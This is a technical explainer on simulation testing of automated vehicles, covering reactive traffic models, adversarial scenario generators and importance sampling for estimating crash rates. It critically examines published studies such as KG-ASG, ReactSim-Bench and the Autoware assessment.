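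Passiveness errors rose by 92, more than the drop in rear collisions could explain. Bergamini and colleagues inspected the scenes and found that the planner would not start at a junction while the cars around it were stationary. It had apparently learned to move off when they did. Log replay had produced false failures in the same experiment, but it hid this real one because the surrounding cars always move off at their recorded times and the planner moves off with them.

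The figure of 124 may be too high for real roads, though, because SimNet's own drivers learned from recordings in a similar way and have the same fault. In some of these scenes, everyone may be waiting for someone else, whereas real drivers would have gone when the light changed.

### Traffic that is too helpful

Simulated traffic that reacts to the vehicle removes false collisions from a test, but it can also remove real ones. Suppose the vehicle pulls out into too small a gap in 100 of every million encounters. On the road, the approaching driver brakes in time in 90 of these cases and hits the vehicle in the other 10. In log replay nobody brakes, so the test produces 100 crashes per million, ten times too many. If the simulated drivers are always alert and always give way, the test produces none, and the fault goes undetected.

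Simulated traffic can be too cautious in some situations and too aggressive in others. Many tests use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the distance and speed of the car ahead. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *nuPlan-R* that IDM traffic is too cautious overall, with longer times to collision than recorded traffic. At junctions, however, it can be dangerous, because the formula doesn't account for cars approaching from the side and IDM cars force their way through where people would yield.

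Peng and colleagues replaced the IDM with a diffusion model trained on recordings. In the new traffic, only the cars most involved with the tested vehicle react, and the rest replay their recorded paths. They ran the same planners on the same difficult scenes in both kinds of traffic. The score below combines safety, comfort and progress, and higher is better.

| Driver of the tested vehicle | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
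|---|---|---|
| The recorded path | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based planner) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |

PDM-Closed fell from first to last of the three planners, although none of them had changed. It stayed first on a more ordinary set of scenes, so the drop seems to depend on how much interaction a scene contains.

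Peng and colleagues conclude that their traffic gives a fairer test, and they have some evidence for this. The divergence between simulated and recorded times to collision fell from 0.062 with IDM to 0.015 with their model. The first row of the table also supports this conclusion, because a path that worked in the real encounter shouldn't do badly when the traffic around it is realistic. But planners may also have an advantage in traffic that resembles them. PDM-Closed uses IDM in its planning, and the learned planners were trained on the same kind of data as the learned traffic. A third kind of traffic, based on neither IDM nor that kind of data, would help to separate the two explanations.

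These results also do not establish that the learned drivers give way as often as people do. Peng and colleagues illustrate yielding with example scenes, but they pool all encounters when comparing times to collision. A simulator could match the pooled distribution and still have too few drivers who refuse to yield.

Making more of the traffic reactive doesn't always improve training. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that planners trained among fully reactive traffic generally had fewer collisions than those trained on log replay. In the last two seconds of six-second runs, though, the planners trained on log replay did better, especially when they replanned most often. An even mix of reactive and replayed traffic was the most robust. The suggested reason is that replayed cars keep the scene from drifting into strange behaviour. These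 results are about training, so they don't settle which mix gives the most accurate test, but small errors build up over time in reactive traffic and not in replayed cars.

### A consistency score with five parts

Some developers of adversarial generators report a single score for interaction. *Learning from Risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a generator in which a language model guides a traffic model. The traffic model is a variational autoencoder based on STRIVE's, trained on nuScenes and on highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

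The language model receives a written description of a scene, including positions, speeds, the road layout and the distances between vehicles. It looks for a pair of vehicles that could come into conflict and picks a dangerous behaviour from a library, such as a cut-in from the right. A second component works out where the conflict should happen, how small the sideways gap should be and how little time should remain before a collision. The language model then sets the weights wᵢ in

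total = Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ

where each Lᵢ measures one property of the scene, such as the sideways gap between two cars. The program adjusts the latent vector to make the total as small as possible. In one example from a car park, the language model made a car 2 metres per second faster, which turned an uneventful scene into an aggressive cut-in.

One of the published terms, max(0, T − TTC)², seems to work against this aim. TTC is the time to collision and T is a safety margin of, for example, two seconds. The term grows as a collision gets closer, so a program that minimises it would make the scene safer, unless the term's weight is negative.

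Wang, Huang and colleagues define interaction consistency as the plain average of five parts:

I = (D + V + P + S + C) / 5

D stands for plausible distances between vehicles, V for continuous velocity, P for feasible manoeuvres, S for spatial coherence and C for the balance of collision risk. The paper gives no formula for any of the five and no pass mark for the average. It reports these results for three versions of the generator:

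| Version | Rare, dangerous events | Trajectory realism | Interaction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model alone | 17.0% | 53.9% | 75.5% |
| With random changes | 21.6% | 50.0% | 73.0% |
| With the language model | 22.8% | 52.3% | 75.4% |

Wang, Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the language model makes the scenes more dangerous without making them less coherent. But random changes produced most of the same increase in danger. The experiments also included only 120 simulated runs in total. Even if each version had been run 120 times, a rise from 17.0% to 22.8% could easily be due to chance.

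The stable consistency score is weak evidence as well. It averages five parts, so 75.4% could mean that four score 90% and the fifth scores 17%. The average also wouldn't have moved if the language model had lowered the distance part by 20 points and raised the other four by 5 each. There is also no score for recorded traffic for comparison. If real scenes scored 76%, 75.4% would be excellent, but if they scored 99%, all three versions would be poor.

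None of the five parts, as the paper describes them, clearly requires one driver to respond to another. The rear car in the opening example has continuous velocity, a feasible manoeuvre and a plausible distance until shortly before the impact. It could score well on most of the parts being averaged without ever reacting to the car in front.

A separate table in the paper compares "extremely challenging" scenes made with the language model and a "relatively safe" baseline:

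| | Relatively safe | Extremely challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Average distance between vehicles | 3.03 m | 0.30 m |
| Average time to collision | 0.89 s | 0.34 s |
| Average time gap to the vehicle ahead | 1.72 s | 3.84 s |

The average distance in the challenging set is a tenth of that in the safe set. If these are the same kinds of scenes that received 75.5% and 75.4% for consistency, either the distance part of the score barely changes when distance changes tenfold, or another part offset the change. An average distance of 0.30 metres is also hard to interpret, because two cars would overlap if it were measured between their centres and would almost touch if it were measured between their edges.

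The safe set is even stranger. Wang, Huang and colleagues require a time to collision of at least five seconds for low risk and put anything up to 1.5 seconds in their most dangerous category. Their "relatively safe" scenes average 0.89 seconds, and 96.2% of them end in a collision. By comparison, STRIVE's rule-based planner crashed in 1.2% of the unaltered nuScenes scenes that Rempe and colleagues tested.

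Several things could explain the 96.2%. The program might count contact between any two road users, or the vehicles might fail to react to one another. The driver under test might be very poor, or the baseline scenes might already contain faults from the traffic model. The paper doesn't establish which. Running the unaltered recordings through the same simulator with the same driver would narrow down the cause, because a high collision rate there would suggest that the problem lies in the test set-up rather than the generated scenes.

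The collision rates are weak evidence of danger until someone explains the baseline. Wang, Huang and colleagues say the rise to 97.1% confirms that the challenging scenes contain more critical interactions, but the difference of 0.9 points is about one run in 120. The stable consistency average doesn't strengthen this evidence because, like the realism scores, it is unrelated to how often such scenes occur in real traffic.

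### Rejecting a scene that fails any check

An alternative to averaging is to discard a scene as soon as it fails one requirement. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *KG-ASG*, describe a generator that works this way. It accepts a path only if

road · signals · dynamics · interaction = 1

where each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A path that fails one of the four checks would score 75% on an average, but here it scores zero and the program rejects it.

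KG-ASG starts from recorded Waymo scenes. A small language model, fine-tuned on examples of crash types, picks one vehicle to cause the collision and up to two others to support it, for instance by blocking an escape route. The program then selects each vehicle's path from 32 candidates. A rule allows only the vehicle picked to cause the collision to hit the tested vehicle, so that an engineer can tell which road user caused the crash.

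This rule had a large effect. A version with the same number of adversaries but no language model to assign the roles caused a collision in 93.0% of scenes, and in 43.6% of scenes the tested vehicle collided with several others. The full version caused a collision in 92.6% of scenes, and the tested vehicle never collided with more than one other. Engineers can learn more from crashes with only one other vehicle, but this test set can't include the pile-ups that happen on real roads. The checks on dynamics are also less strict in practice than the formula suggests. With all constraints active, 13.0% of the results still exceeded the limit on acceleration and 19.4% exceeded the limit on sideways acceleration.

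The 92.6% collision rate comes from runs in which the tested vehicle replayed its recorded path and couldn't avoid anything. When a controller that could react drove the vehicle, the rate was between 39.0% and 47.4%, depending on the controller. Wang, Xiong and colleagues caution against comparing these rates directly, because a controller that can brake or steer changes the encounter. For the same reason, we can learn very little from the 92.6% rate about how any driving system would perform.

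KG-ASG then makes up to five more attempts at the scenes where the controller avoided a collision. It adjusts the adversary's timing or position to meet the path the controller has just driven, then runs the scene again. If the controller braked early, for example, KG-ASG delays the adversary's move to leave less room for braking. These extra attempts raised the collision rates to between 51.8% and 55.4%.

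Such retries are useful for finding faults, but they are very unlike natural reactions. Within each run, the adversary follows a path chosen beforehand, much like the fixed path in the CARS replay. Between runs, the program uses knowledge that no human driver could have. A person can't see how the other car brakes and then repeat the same cut-in with better timing. The gates can rule out some kinds of incoherent scene, but passing them doesn't show that the adversary or its supporters would have responded plausibly if the tested vehicle had driven differently.

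### Changing what the tested vehicle does

A more direct check is to keep the starting scene and the simulated drivers the same, change what the tested vehicle does, and see whether those drivers adapt. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this check, with 2,636 eight-second scenes.

Zhang and colleagues used a planner to generate new paths for the tested vehicle. On some paths it turns a different way from the recorded driver, on others it takes a different lane or position, and on the rest it follows the same route faster or slower. Software removed paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, broke physical limits or caused too little conflict. People then checked the remaining paths, partly to make sure the other drivers could reasonably avoid a collision. Log replay produced a collision with the tested vehicle in 83.46% of the final scenes.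 Because the scenes were selected for conflict, this figure doesn't measure log replay's usual error rate.

The table compares six learned traffic models under two conditions. In the first, the model drives every vehicle, including the tested one, as in Waymo's Sim Agents competition. In the second, the tested vehicle follows its new path and the model controls only the others. The last two columns give the average number of vehicles per scene that were at fault in a collision with the tested vehicle.

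| Traffic model | Distance from recorded paths | Collisions, model drives everyone | Collisions, new path imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |

Log replay had 0.983 such collisions per scene with the new path imposed, so all six models react to some extent. But the three that stay closest to the recordings had 11 to 15 times as many collisions in the second condition as in the first. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that controls every vehicle can coordinate them. It determines the tested vehicle's next move, so it can move the other vehicles using information that nobody has on the road.

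The imposed paths are also more dangerous than the ones the models chose, so the size of the increase doesn't measure this coordination alone. Imposing a harmless change, such as driving slightly slower on an empty stretch, would help separate the two effects.

How closely a model matches the recordings is a poor guide to how well it reacts. MTR's simulated paths deviate about three times as far from the recorded ones as SMART's do, but it has almost the same number of collisions when the tested vehicle does something new. Its paths also deviate further than CTG's, but it has less than a quarter as many collisions. How often a model updates its plans also matters. In the main comparison, the models replanned twice a second, and a car at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres between updates. More frequent updates generally helped, although for some models the extra steps also let errors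 accumulate.

Even the best models have about one at-fault collision for every seven scenes, in situations that human reviewers judged avoidable. A developer who uses one of them as background traffic should therefore expect some false collisions, though far fewer than with log replay.

The benchmark is much less suited to detecting simulated drivers who are too accommodating. Its main scores improve as collisions and close calls become rarer, and are best when there are none. A model whose drivers gently stopped whenever the tested vehicle came near could score very well, even if real drivers would often have kept going.

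If the tested vehicle suddenly changes lane and the car behind starts braking in the same instant, the simulated driver has probably used information that a person wouldn't have had. The careful driver in Regulation 157 takes 0.75 seconds to react. A tester could measure the delay in thousands of runs and compare it with delays in recorded encounters, including the slow reactions of people who weren't paying attention.

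Testers can also compare *gap acceptance*, the size of gap in traffic a driver will pull into. For each gap length, they would count how many drivers went and how many waited, both in the recordings and in simulation. Suppose 40% of drivers take a five-second gap in both, but 5% of recorded drivers and no simulated drivers take a three-second gap. Most of the simulated traffic would look right, but it would lack the drivers who force others to brake. Testers should compare yielding the same way, with separate counts for different speeds and distances, because a driver who can yield at 30 metres may not be able to at 10.

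Recordings can support such comparisons for common behaviour but will often be too few to measure rare lapses. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 recorded encounters in which every driver braked to show that fewer than one driver in 1,000 fails to brake for a car pulling out. When the data give only a range for how often drivers respond, testers can run the simulation at both ends. In the earlier example, with 100 bad pull-outs per million encounters, recordings might show only that between 80% and 95% of approaching drivers brake in time. The crash rate from this fault would then be between 5 and 20 per million encounters.

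## Converting skewed test results into a crash rate

Checks on avoidability, movement and interaction can make every scenario in a test set fair and believable, but they leave the mix of scenarios as skewed as before. A tester who knows exactly how skewed the mix is can correct for it with arithmetic. This method, called *importance sampling*, has long been used in finance, insurance and telecommunications, where the events that matter are also rare.

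### Weighting each failure

The tester draws n scenarios from the test distribution q and runs the system in each one. Let yᵢ be 1 if the system fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 if it passes. The tester multiplies each result by its *importance weight*, p/q, and takes the average:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

If a scenario is 1,000 times as common in the test set as on the road, a failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure. To see why this gives the right answer, take the average of one weighted result over everything that q might produce:

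Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · P(failure in x) = Σ p(x) · P(failure in x)

The q terms cancel, leaving the crash rate on the right-hand side. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that if many teams repeated the whole exercise, their estimates would average out to the true rate, though any one team's estimate could still be far off.

In the invented set where half the cut-ins are tight, the weight of a tight cut-in is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The 960 runs produce about 96 crashes, so the estimate is 96 × 0.00002 / 960, or two crashes per million cut-ins, which is the true rate. Drawing from p would take 48 million runs to produce as many crashes.

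The proof requires the tester to know p and q well enough to compute their ratio for each scenario. This rules out hill-climbing searches such as STRIVE's, which don't draw from any known q. The proof also requires q to be above zero for every scenario that can both occur on the road and end in a failure. Where q is zero, the sum on the left omits the scenario and its share of the crash rate.

The best q would draw only failures, in the proportions in which they happen on the road. If each scenario either always or never ends in a failure, every weight equals the crash rate, so a single test gives it exactly. Nobody can use this q, because writing it down requires already knowing the crash rate. But a sampler for estimating risk should try to approximate it by favouring scenarios that are both dangerous and common.

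### Systems A and B after reweighting

The test set in the earlier comparison of systems A and B fails the coverage condition, because it contains no ordinary encounters. The weights are 0.000999 / 0.2 ≈ 0.005 for a hard encounter and 0.000001 / 0.8 = 0.00000125 for an extreme one. On average, the weighted results are:

A: 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.00000125 ≈ 1.5 per million

B: 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.00000125 ≈ 1.1 per million

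| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Test failure rate | 40% | 8% |
| Reweighted estimate, per million encounters | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| True crash rate, per million encounters | 2.5 | 11.1 |

Reweighting has replaced an enormous overstatement with an understatement. B's estimate is a tenth of its true rate, and B still looks safer than A. Both estimates are correct only as counts of the crashes that happen in hard and extreme encounters, per million encounters of all kinds. The tester could not tell from the test results that crashes in other encounters had been left out.

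Suppose the tester now draws half of the tests from p and keeps the old mix for the other half. Every encounter that can happen on the road can happen in the tests, so the estimate is unbiased again. But B fails in only one ordinary encounter in 100,000, and ordinary encounters make up only about half of the tests. The tester will therefore see about one such failure in every 200,000 tests of B, and about one in every 2 million tests of A.

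With 20,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that B has no ordinary failure, in which case the estimate will usually be around 1.1 per million. If an ordinary failure occurs, it has a weight of about 2 and adds 2 / 20,000, or 100 per million, to the estimate. The average over many sets of 20,000 tests is 11.1 per million, as proved, but hardly any single set gives an estimate close to that.

Sampling from the mixture doesn't necessarily require fewer tests than ordinary sampling either. To estimate B's crash rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 15.6 million tests from the mixture but only 8.7 million from p. For A, the tester would need about 31 million from the mixture and 38 million from p. The mixture reduces the number of tests for A by about a fifth, but increases it for B by about 80% because most of B's crashes happen in the encounters that the skew made less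 common.

### Lane changes in Michigan

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) applied importance sampling to cars that move into the lane ahead of an automated vehicle. They took p from recordings of ordinary driving in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The recordings contained 403,581 lane changes, and they built their model from the roughly 174,000 in which the car moving in was slower than the one behind it.

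Three random quantities describe each lane change: the speed of the car moving in, the distance to it, and the time to collision. Zhao and colleagues kept the speed distribution from the recordings and skewed the other two. They chose how far to skew them using the *cross-entropy method*, which simulates a batch of lane changes, picks out the ones that end in the event of interest, shifts the test distribution towards them (taking their weights into account), and repeats. For crashes, with 500 lane changes per batch, the search mostly shortened the time to collision. For conflicts, which depend on how close the vehicles get, it mostly shortened the distance.

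Zhao and colleagues tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on a 2011 Volvo's. They compared how far it had to drive with natural and with skewed lane changes before the estimate was within 20% at 80% confidence.

| Event | Miles, natural | Miles, skewed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
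| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only a small part of the first ratio. It cut the number of simulated lane changes needed to estimate the conflict rate from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from a difference in which miles were counted. The natural figure includes the average of 7.64 miles that a driver covers between such lane changes, while the skewed figure includes only the lane changes themselves. A tester who simulated natural lane changes and skipped the driving in between would save those miles too. The gain from the skew itself should be larger for crashes than for conflicts, because importance sampling generally helps more for rarer events.

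Zhao and colleagues checked the method by also running the natural simulation, and the two estimates converged to the same value. This is good evidence that the reweighting works, but not that p is right, because both estimates rely on the same model of lane changes.

### From one lane change to a street full of traffic

Two skewed numbers are easy to reweight. In a traffic scene, though, every driver acts many times, and the weight of a run is a product with one factor for each action:

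weight = Π p(action | situation) / q(action | situation)

If ten drivers each act ten times a second for ten seconds, a run's weight is the product of 1,000 factors. If each factor is typically about 10% above or below 1, one ordinary-looking run can easily have 20 or more times the weight of another, which makes the average very unstable.

The *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, a method from 2021, avoids most of this by skewing very little. It changes only the critical variables at critical moments and leaves everything else at its natural frequency, according to *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022). An unchanged action has the same probability under p and q, so its factor is exactly 1 and doesn't change the product.

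Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, set out how a recent version picks those moments. At each step, and for each manoeuvre open to each nearby driver, the program computes

criticality = P(manoeuvre | situation) · P(crash | situation, manoeuvre)

The driver with the highest total becomes the adversary for that step, and everyone else drives naturally. The program then multiplies the probability of the adversary's dangerous manoeuvres by 3,000, up to a limit of 0.1 for collisions at intersections and 0.01 for other collisions.

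Suppose a driver approaching a junction has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running the red light into the test vehicle's path, and the program raises this to 3%. If the driver runs the light and a crash follows, it counts as 1/3,000 of a crash. If the driver stops, the test's weight is multiplied by 0.99999 / 0.97, or about 1.03. The first factor in the criticality is how often people really do something, so a common mistake takes priority over an equally dangerous rare one. Generators that maximise danger alone do not account for how common a mistake is.

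The second factor, the chance of a crash after a given manoeuvre, depends on how the system under test will respond. Nobody knows this beforehand, so the program uses a surrogate model. Learning the factor from simulated driving is difficult because of the curse of rarity. *Dense reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2023, addresses this problem. In Yang and colleagues' 2024 version, training deletes the uneventful moments from each run and joins the critical ones together, so the signal from a crash passes directly back to the moments that led to it.

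Yang and colleagues used this in an *adaptive testing environment*, which combines several surrogates and adjusts the mix to suit the system under test. In their scenarios, which last up to 20 seconds, an automated vehicle tries to overtake a car that may pull out to pass a slower one. They counted the tests needed to reach the same precision using natural traffic, an equal mix of three surrogates, and a mix adjusted during testing.

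| System under test | Natural traffic | Equal mix | Adjusted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 123 million | 4.5 million | 2.8 million |
| The same model, recalibrated | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Reinforcement-learning agent | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

The equal mix reduced the number of tests by a factor of 27 to 36, and the adjusted mix by a factor of 43 to 46. These factors count tests instead of miles, so they reflect the gain from importance sampling itself much more closely than Zhao and colleagues' headline figures do. Learning the right mix took fewer than 50,000 tests in each case. For all three systems, the equal mix converged to the same crash rate as natural traffic, and the adjusted mix agreed with the equal mix.

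The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends heavily on the choice of surrogates. When Yang and colleagues tested the Intelligent Driver Model in an environment built on a single, more conservative surrogate, the estimate did not converge to the true rate. They attribute this to critical scenarios that the surrogate left out. They could detect this error only because they had also run the natural simulation.

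### The 2025 assessment of Autoware

Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, on a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. One part of their assessment tested basic competence in 14 staged scenarios and gave no crash rate. In the other part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps through traffic made more dangerous than normal, and the researchers reweighted the crashes to estimate a rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan.

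They report a speedup of "orders of magnitude" but no check of Autoware's crash rate against unamplified traffic. Such a check would have required unusually little driving because Autoware crashed so often. At one crash every 332 miles, about 32,000 miles of natural traffic would produce the 96 crashes needed to estimate the rate to within 20%. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that is about 2,100 hours of driving. The amplified test took 936 hours on several cloud machines, so a direct comparison was feasible if the simulator runs at about the speed of real traffic. Importance sampling is far more valuable for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, which would need about 32 million miles for an equally precise estimate.

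Liu and colleagues describe the adversary's new behaviour as a blend of natural driving and amplified danger, but their printed formula contains only the amplified part. Without the natural part, the adversary would never make a manoeuvre that the surrogate rates as harmless, even if Autoware couldn't handle it, so the tests would miss such failures. Their simulation code may well include the natural part.

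The estimate also leaves out laps in which the vehicle got stuck. It doesn't account for mistakes in perception either, because Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of other road users.

### When the natural distribution is wrong

The weight is proportional to p, so any error in p changes the estimated crash rate by the same factor. If tight cut-ins happen once in 50,000 cut-ins but the tester assumes once in 100,000, the invented vehicle's true crash rate is four per million, and the tester will still report two. Running more tests reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the error in p. The usual margin of error doesn't include the error in p either, because it only reflects the randomness of the sampling.

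The lane-change study shows how hard it is to establish p for the scenarios that determine the crash rate. The 47.1 million miles in the crash row correspond to about 6.2 million natural lane changes. By Zhao and colleagues' formula for the number of tests, this implies roughly one crash per 150,000 lane changes. They fitted their model to about 174,000 recorded lane changes, so the recordings would contain about one as dangerous as those that determine the crash rate. The estimated frequency of such lane changes therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve fitted to the safer ones.

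They found that an exponential curve and a Pareto curve fit the inverse of the time to collision almost equally well by their measure, and they chose the exponential for simplicity. Two such curves can look nearly identical in ordinary driving but differ greatly in the tail. For example, if an exponential and a mildly heavy-tailed Pareto (with a shape parameter of 0.1) have the same average, the share of cases above any given value never differs between them by more than about 2.5 percentage points. But the exponential puts one case in 22,000 beyond ten times the average, while the Pareto puts about one in 1,800 there. If all the crashes happened in that region, the choice of curve would change the estimated crash rate twelvefold.

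A tester can also adjust p to match known crash figures. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a probability of failing to notice other vehicles, lights or signs for a certain time, and tuned these probabilities to five years of Michigan crash records. Their simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to the records.

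This is a much better basis than a traffic model with no crashes in its data, but the agreement mostly shows that the tuning worked. Different patterns of human error could produce the same number of crashes. In one version of p, drivers might look away often but briefly, and in another, rarely but for several seconds. A vehicle that is good at dodging a driver who looks up late would have fewer crashes in the first version than in the second, although both match the Michigan records. Crash records from a second city that weren't used in the tuning would be a stronger check, as would comparing how long simulated and real drivers look away.

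### A few very large weights

Even if p is exactly right, a poorly suited q can make the estimate unstable. Suppose 1,000 failures each have a weight of 0.00001, and one more has a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 0.51, and the single failure accounts for 98% of that total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one observation.

A tester can detect this by checking how much of the estimate comes from its largest few weights. Discarding the unusual result as an outlier, or capping every weight, makes the estimate too low. For system B, ignoring the rare failure with a weight of 2 brings the estimate back to 1.1 per million. Liu and colleagues' limits of 0.1 and 0.01 apply instead to the amplified probabilities. These limits change q, and the weights change to match, so the estimate stays unbiased.

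Mixing several surrogates protects against large weights. If a third of the tests come from each of three samplers, no weight can be more than three times what it would have been under the most suitable one alone. The price is that some of the tests come from samplers that suit the vehicle badly. In their 2022 paper, Yang and colleagues reduce this cost after the tests have finished, using *control variates*. A control variate is a quantity whose true average is already known and which tends to rise and fall with the result. For a mixture q made of samplers q₁, q₂ and so on, one such quantity is

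qⱼ(x) / q(x) − 1

The tester can subtract any multiple of a control variate, a quantity whose average under q is zero, from each weighted result without changing the expected answer. With well-chosen multiples, the subtraction cancels much of the scatter. In theory, the estimate is then at least as precise as one made using the best sampler alone, with only that sampler's share of the tests.

Long scenarios have a very large number of possible multiples. Ten samplers and ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second give 10¹⁰² combinations, so Yang and colleagues consider only the critical moments and treat runs with different numbers of them separately. In overtaking scenarios, this reduced the number of tests by about another factor of ten.

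### Failures that the sampler never reaches

A kind of failure that never appears in the tests is harder to notice than a large weight, because it produces no odd result. Suppose x measures how assertively another driver merges, and follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The automated vehicle crashes if x is 4 or more, when the driver forces a way in, or if x is −3 or less, when the driver hesitates and stops in its path. There are about 1,382 crashes per million merges, and hesitant drivers cause about 1,350 of them.

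The tester knows only about the pushy drivers and draws x from a bell curve centred on 4. About half the tests end in a crash. After 10,000 tests, the weighted estimate is 32 crashes per million, with a 95% margin of error of about ±4%. The true rate is 44 times as high, even though the small margin makes the estimate look reliable.

The coverage condition holds here because a bell curve never reaches zero. A draw of −3 is possible and would have a weight of about 485 million, but the chance of a draw that low in 10,000 tests is about one in 80 million. The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, but only because its expected value includes results that testers will almost certainly never see.

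Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this happens in general for two-sided examples like this one. As failures become rarer, the estimate's true relative error grows exponentially, while the error the tester measures almost certainly stays modest. In a longer version of the work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain that nearly all the samples fall around the one kind of failure the sampler was built for, so the results look the same as they would if the other kind didn't exist.

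Their analysis uses *dominating points*, each of which is the most likely failure in its own part of the scenario space. After the variables are rescaled to have the same spread and no correlation, a flat surface through a dominating point a, at right angles to the line from the average scenario to a, divides the space in two. The point a accounts for all the failures on the far side of the surface from the average scenario. Any failures on the near side need a dominating point of their own. In the merging example there are two dominating points, at 4 and −3. Sampling from a mixture of bell curves, one centred on each dominating point, gives a reliable estimate with a manageable number of tests, but missing even one point can ruin the estimate. Adaptive stress testing would return only the point at −3.

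Arief and colleagues measured the effect in a two-dimensional example with two dominating points, where they could compute the true probability separately. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though its measured relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a method that approaches rare failures through a series of less rare ones, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but choosing two requires knowing or guessing how many kinds of failure there are.

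Zhao and colleagues also used the cross-entropy method with one simple probability curve for each variable. That danger was smaller in their case because a cut-in mostly gets worse in one direction, as the gap and the time to collision shrink. They could also check their results against the natural simulation.

### Estimating an upper limit instead

Arief and colleagues' remedy is to calculate a value that the failure probability shouldn't exceed, rather than estimate the probability exactly. The method assumes that the failures have a property called *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that if the system fails in one scenario, it also fails in every scenario that is at least as extreme in all respects.

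Under this assumption, a vehicle that avoids a crash when the car ahead brakes at 5 m/s² from 10 metres closer than usual must also avoid one whenever that car brakes more gently from the same distance or further away. Each pass therefore implies that the vehicle would also pass every scenario in a rectangle of milder ones. The method treats everything outside these rectangles as a failure, so the region it marks as failures contains all the real failures and probably some passes as well.

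This region has a jagged edge with many corners, and each corner can add a dominating point. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary, then adjust its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the cleared rectangles. An optimiser finds the dominating points of the smoothed region one by one. The program then samples around all of them and reweights the results to calculate the region's probability. Because the region is, if anything, too large, this probability is an upper limit on the crash rate.

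In the two-dimensional example, the limits always contained the true value, even though the first batch of tests came from the same single-curve sampler that had missed half of the probability. Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following another for 60 seconds, with the leader choosing a new random acceleration every 4 seconds. In one setting, smoothing the jagged region reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42. Nobody knows the true crash probability in that experiment, and natural sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The evidence that the simpler methods underestimated it is that other methods, which can also underestimate, gave higher estimates.

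The guarantee requires a known p in which extreme values are very rare. The first version works with bell curves, and the longer one extends it to other distributions with similarly thin tails. The guarantee also requires orthogonal monotonicity, which is harder to accept for driving in general. At a junction, a car that crosses the test vehicle's path early passes in front of it, and one that crosses late passes behind, so only the timings in between lead to a crash. If the vehicle passed the test with a very early car, the method would wrongly treat those dangerous timings as safe. Liu and colleagues found a fault in Autoware with the same structure, in which the vehicle froze at a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it.

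Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover such cases, and they describe even the car-following example as only close to monotone. They suggest it may be possible to reformulate other problems so that the assumption holds.

A cruder safeguard needs no assumption about the shape of the failures. The tester reserves some tests for encounters drawn only from p and applies the rule of three to them. In the mixture for system B, 10,000 of the 20,000 tests are natural encounters. If none of them ends in a crash, the tester can be 95% confident that B's crash rate is no higher than about 300 per million encounters, regardless of the weighted estimate. To support a limit of 10 per million, the tester would need about 300,000 natural encounters without a crash, and B has less than a 5% chance of achieving that.

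## Failures the search does not look for

Importance sampling can correct how much each recorded failure counts, but it can't add failures that the tests never recorded. A failure can be missing because the sampler never reached it, the tester didn't define it as a failure, the search kept returning to a different one, engineers had already tuned the system on the same tests, or the simulator gave the planner information that a real vehicle has to work out for itself.

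### Harm without a collision

Most adversarial generators reward collisions or near-collisions, so they can miss other failures, such as a driverless car stopping across the exit of a fire station.

NHTSA (2026), the American vehicle-safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles in July about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. It had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA's administrator added that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". A delayed ambulance may harm a patient several streets away, whom the simulator does not model.

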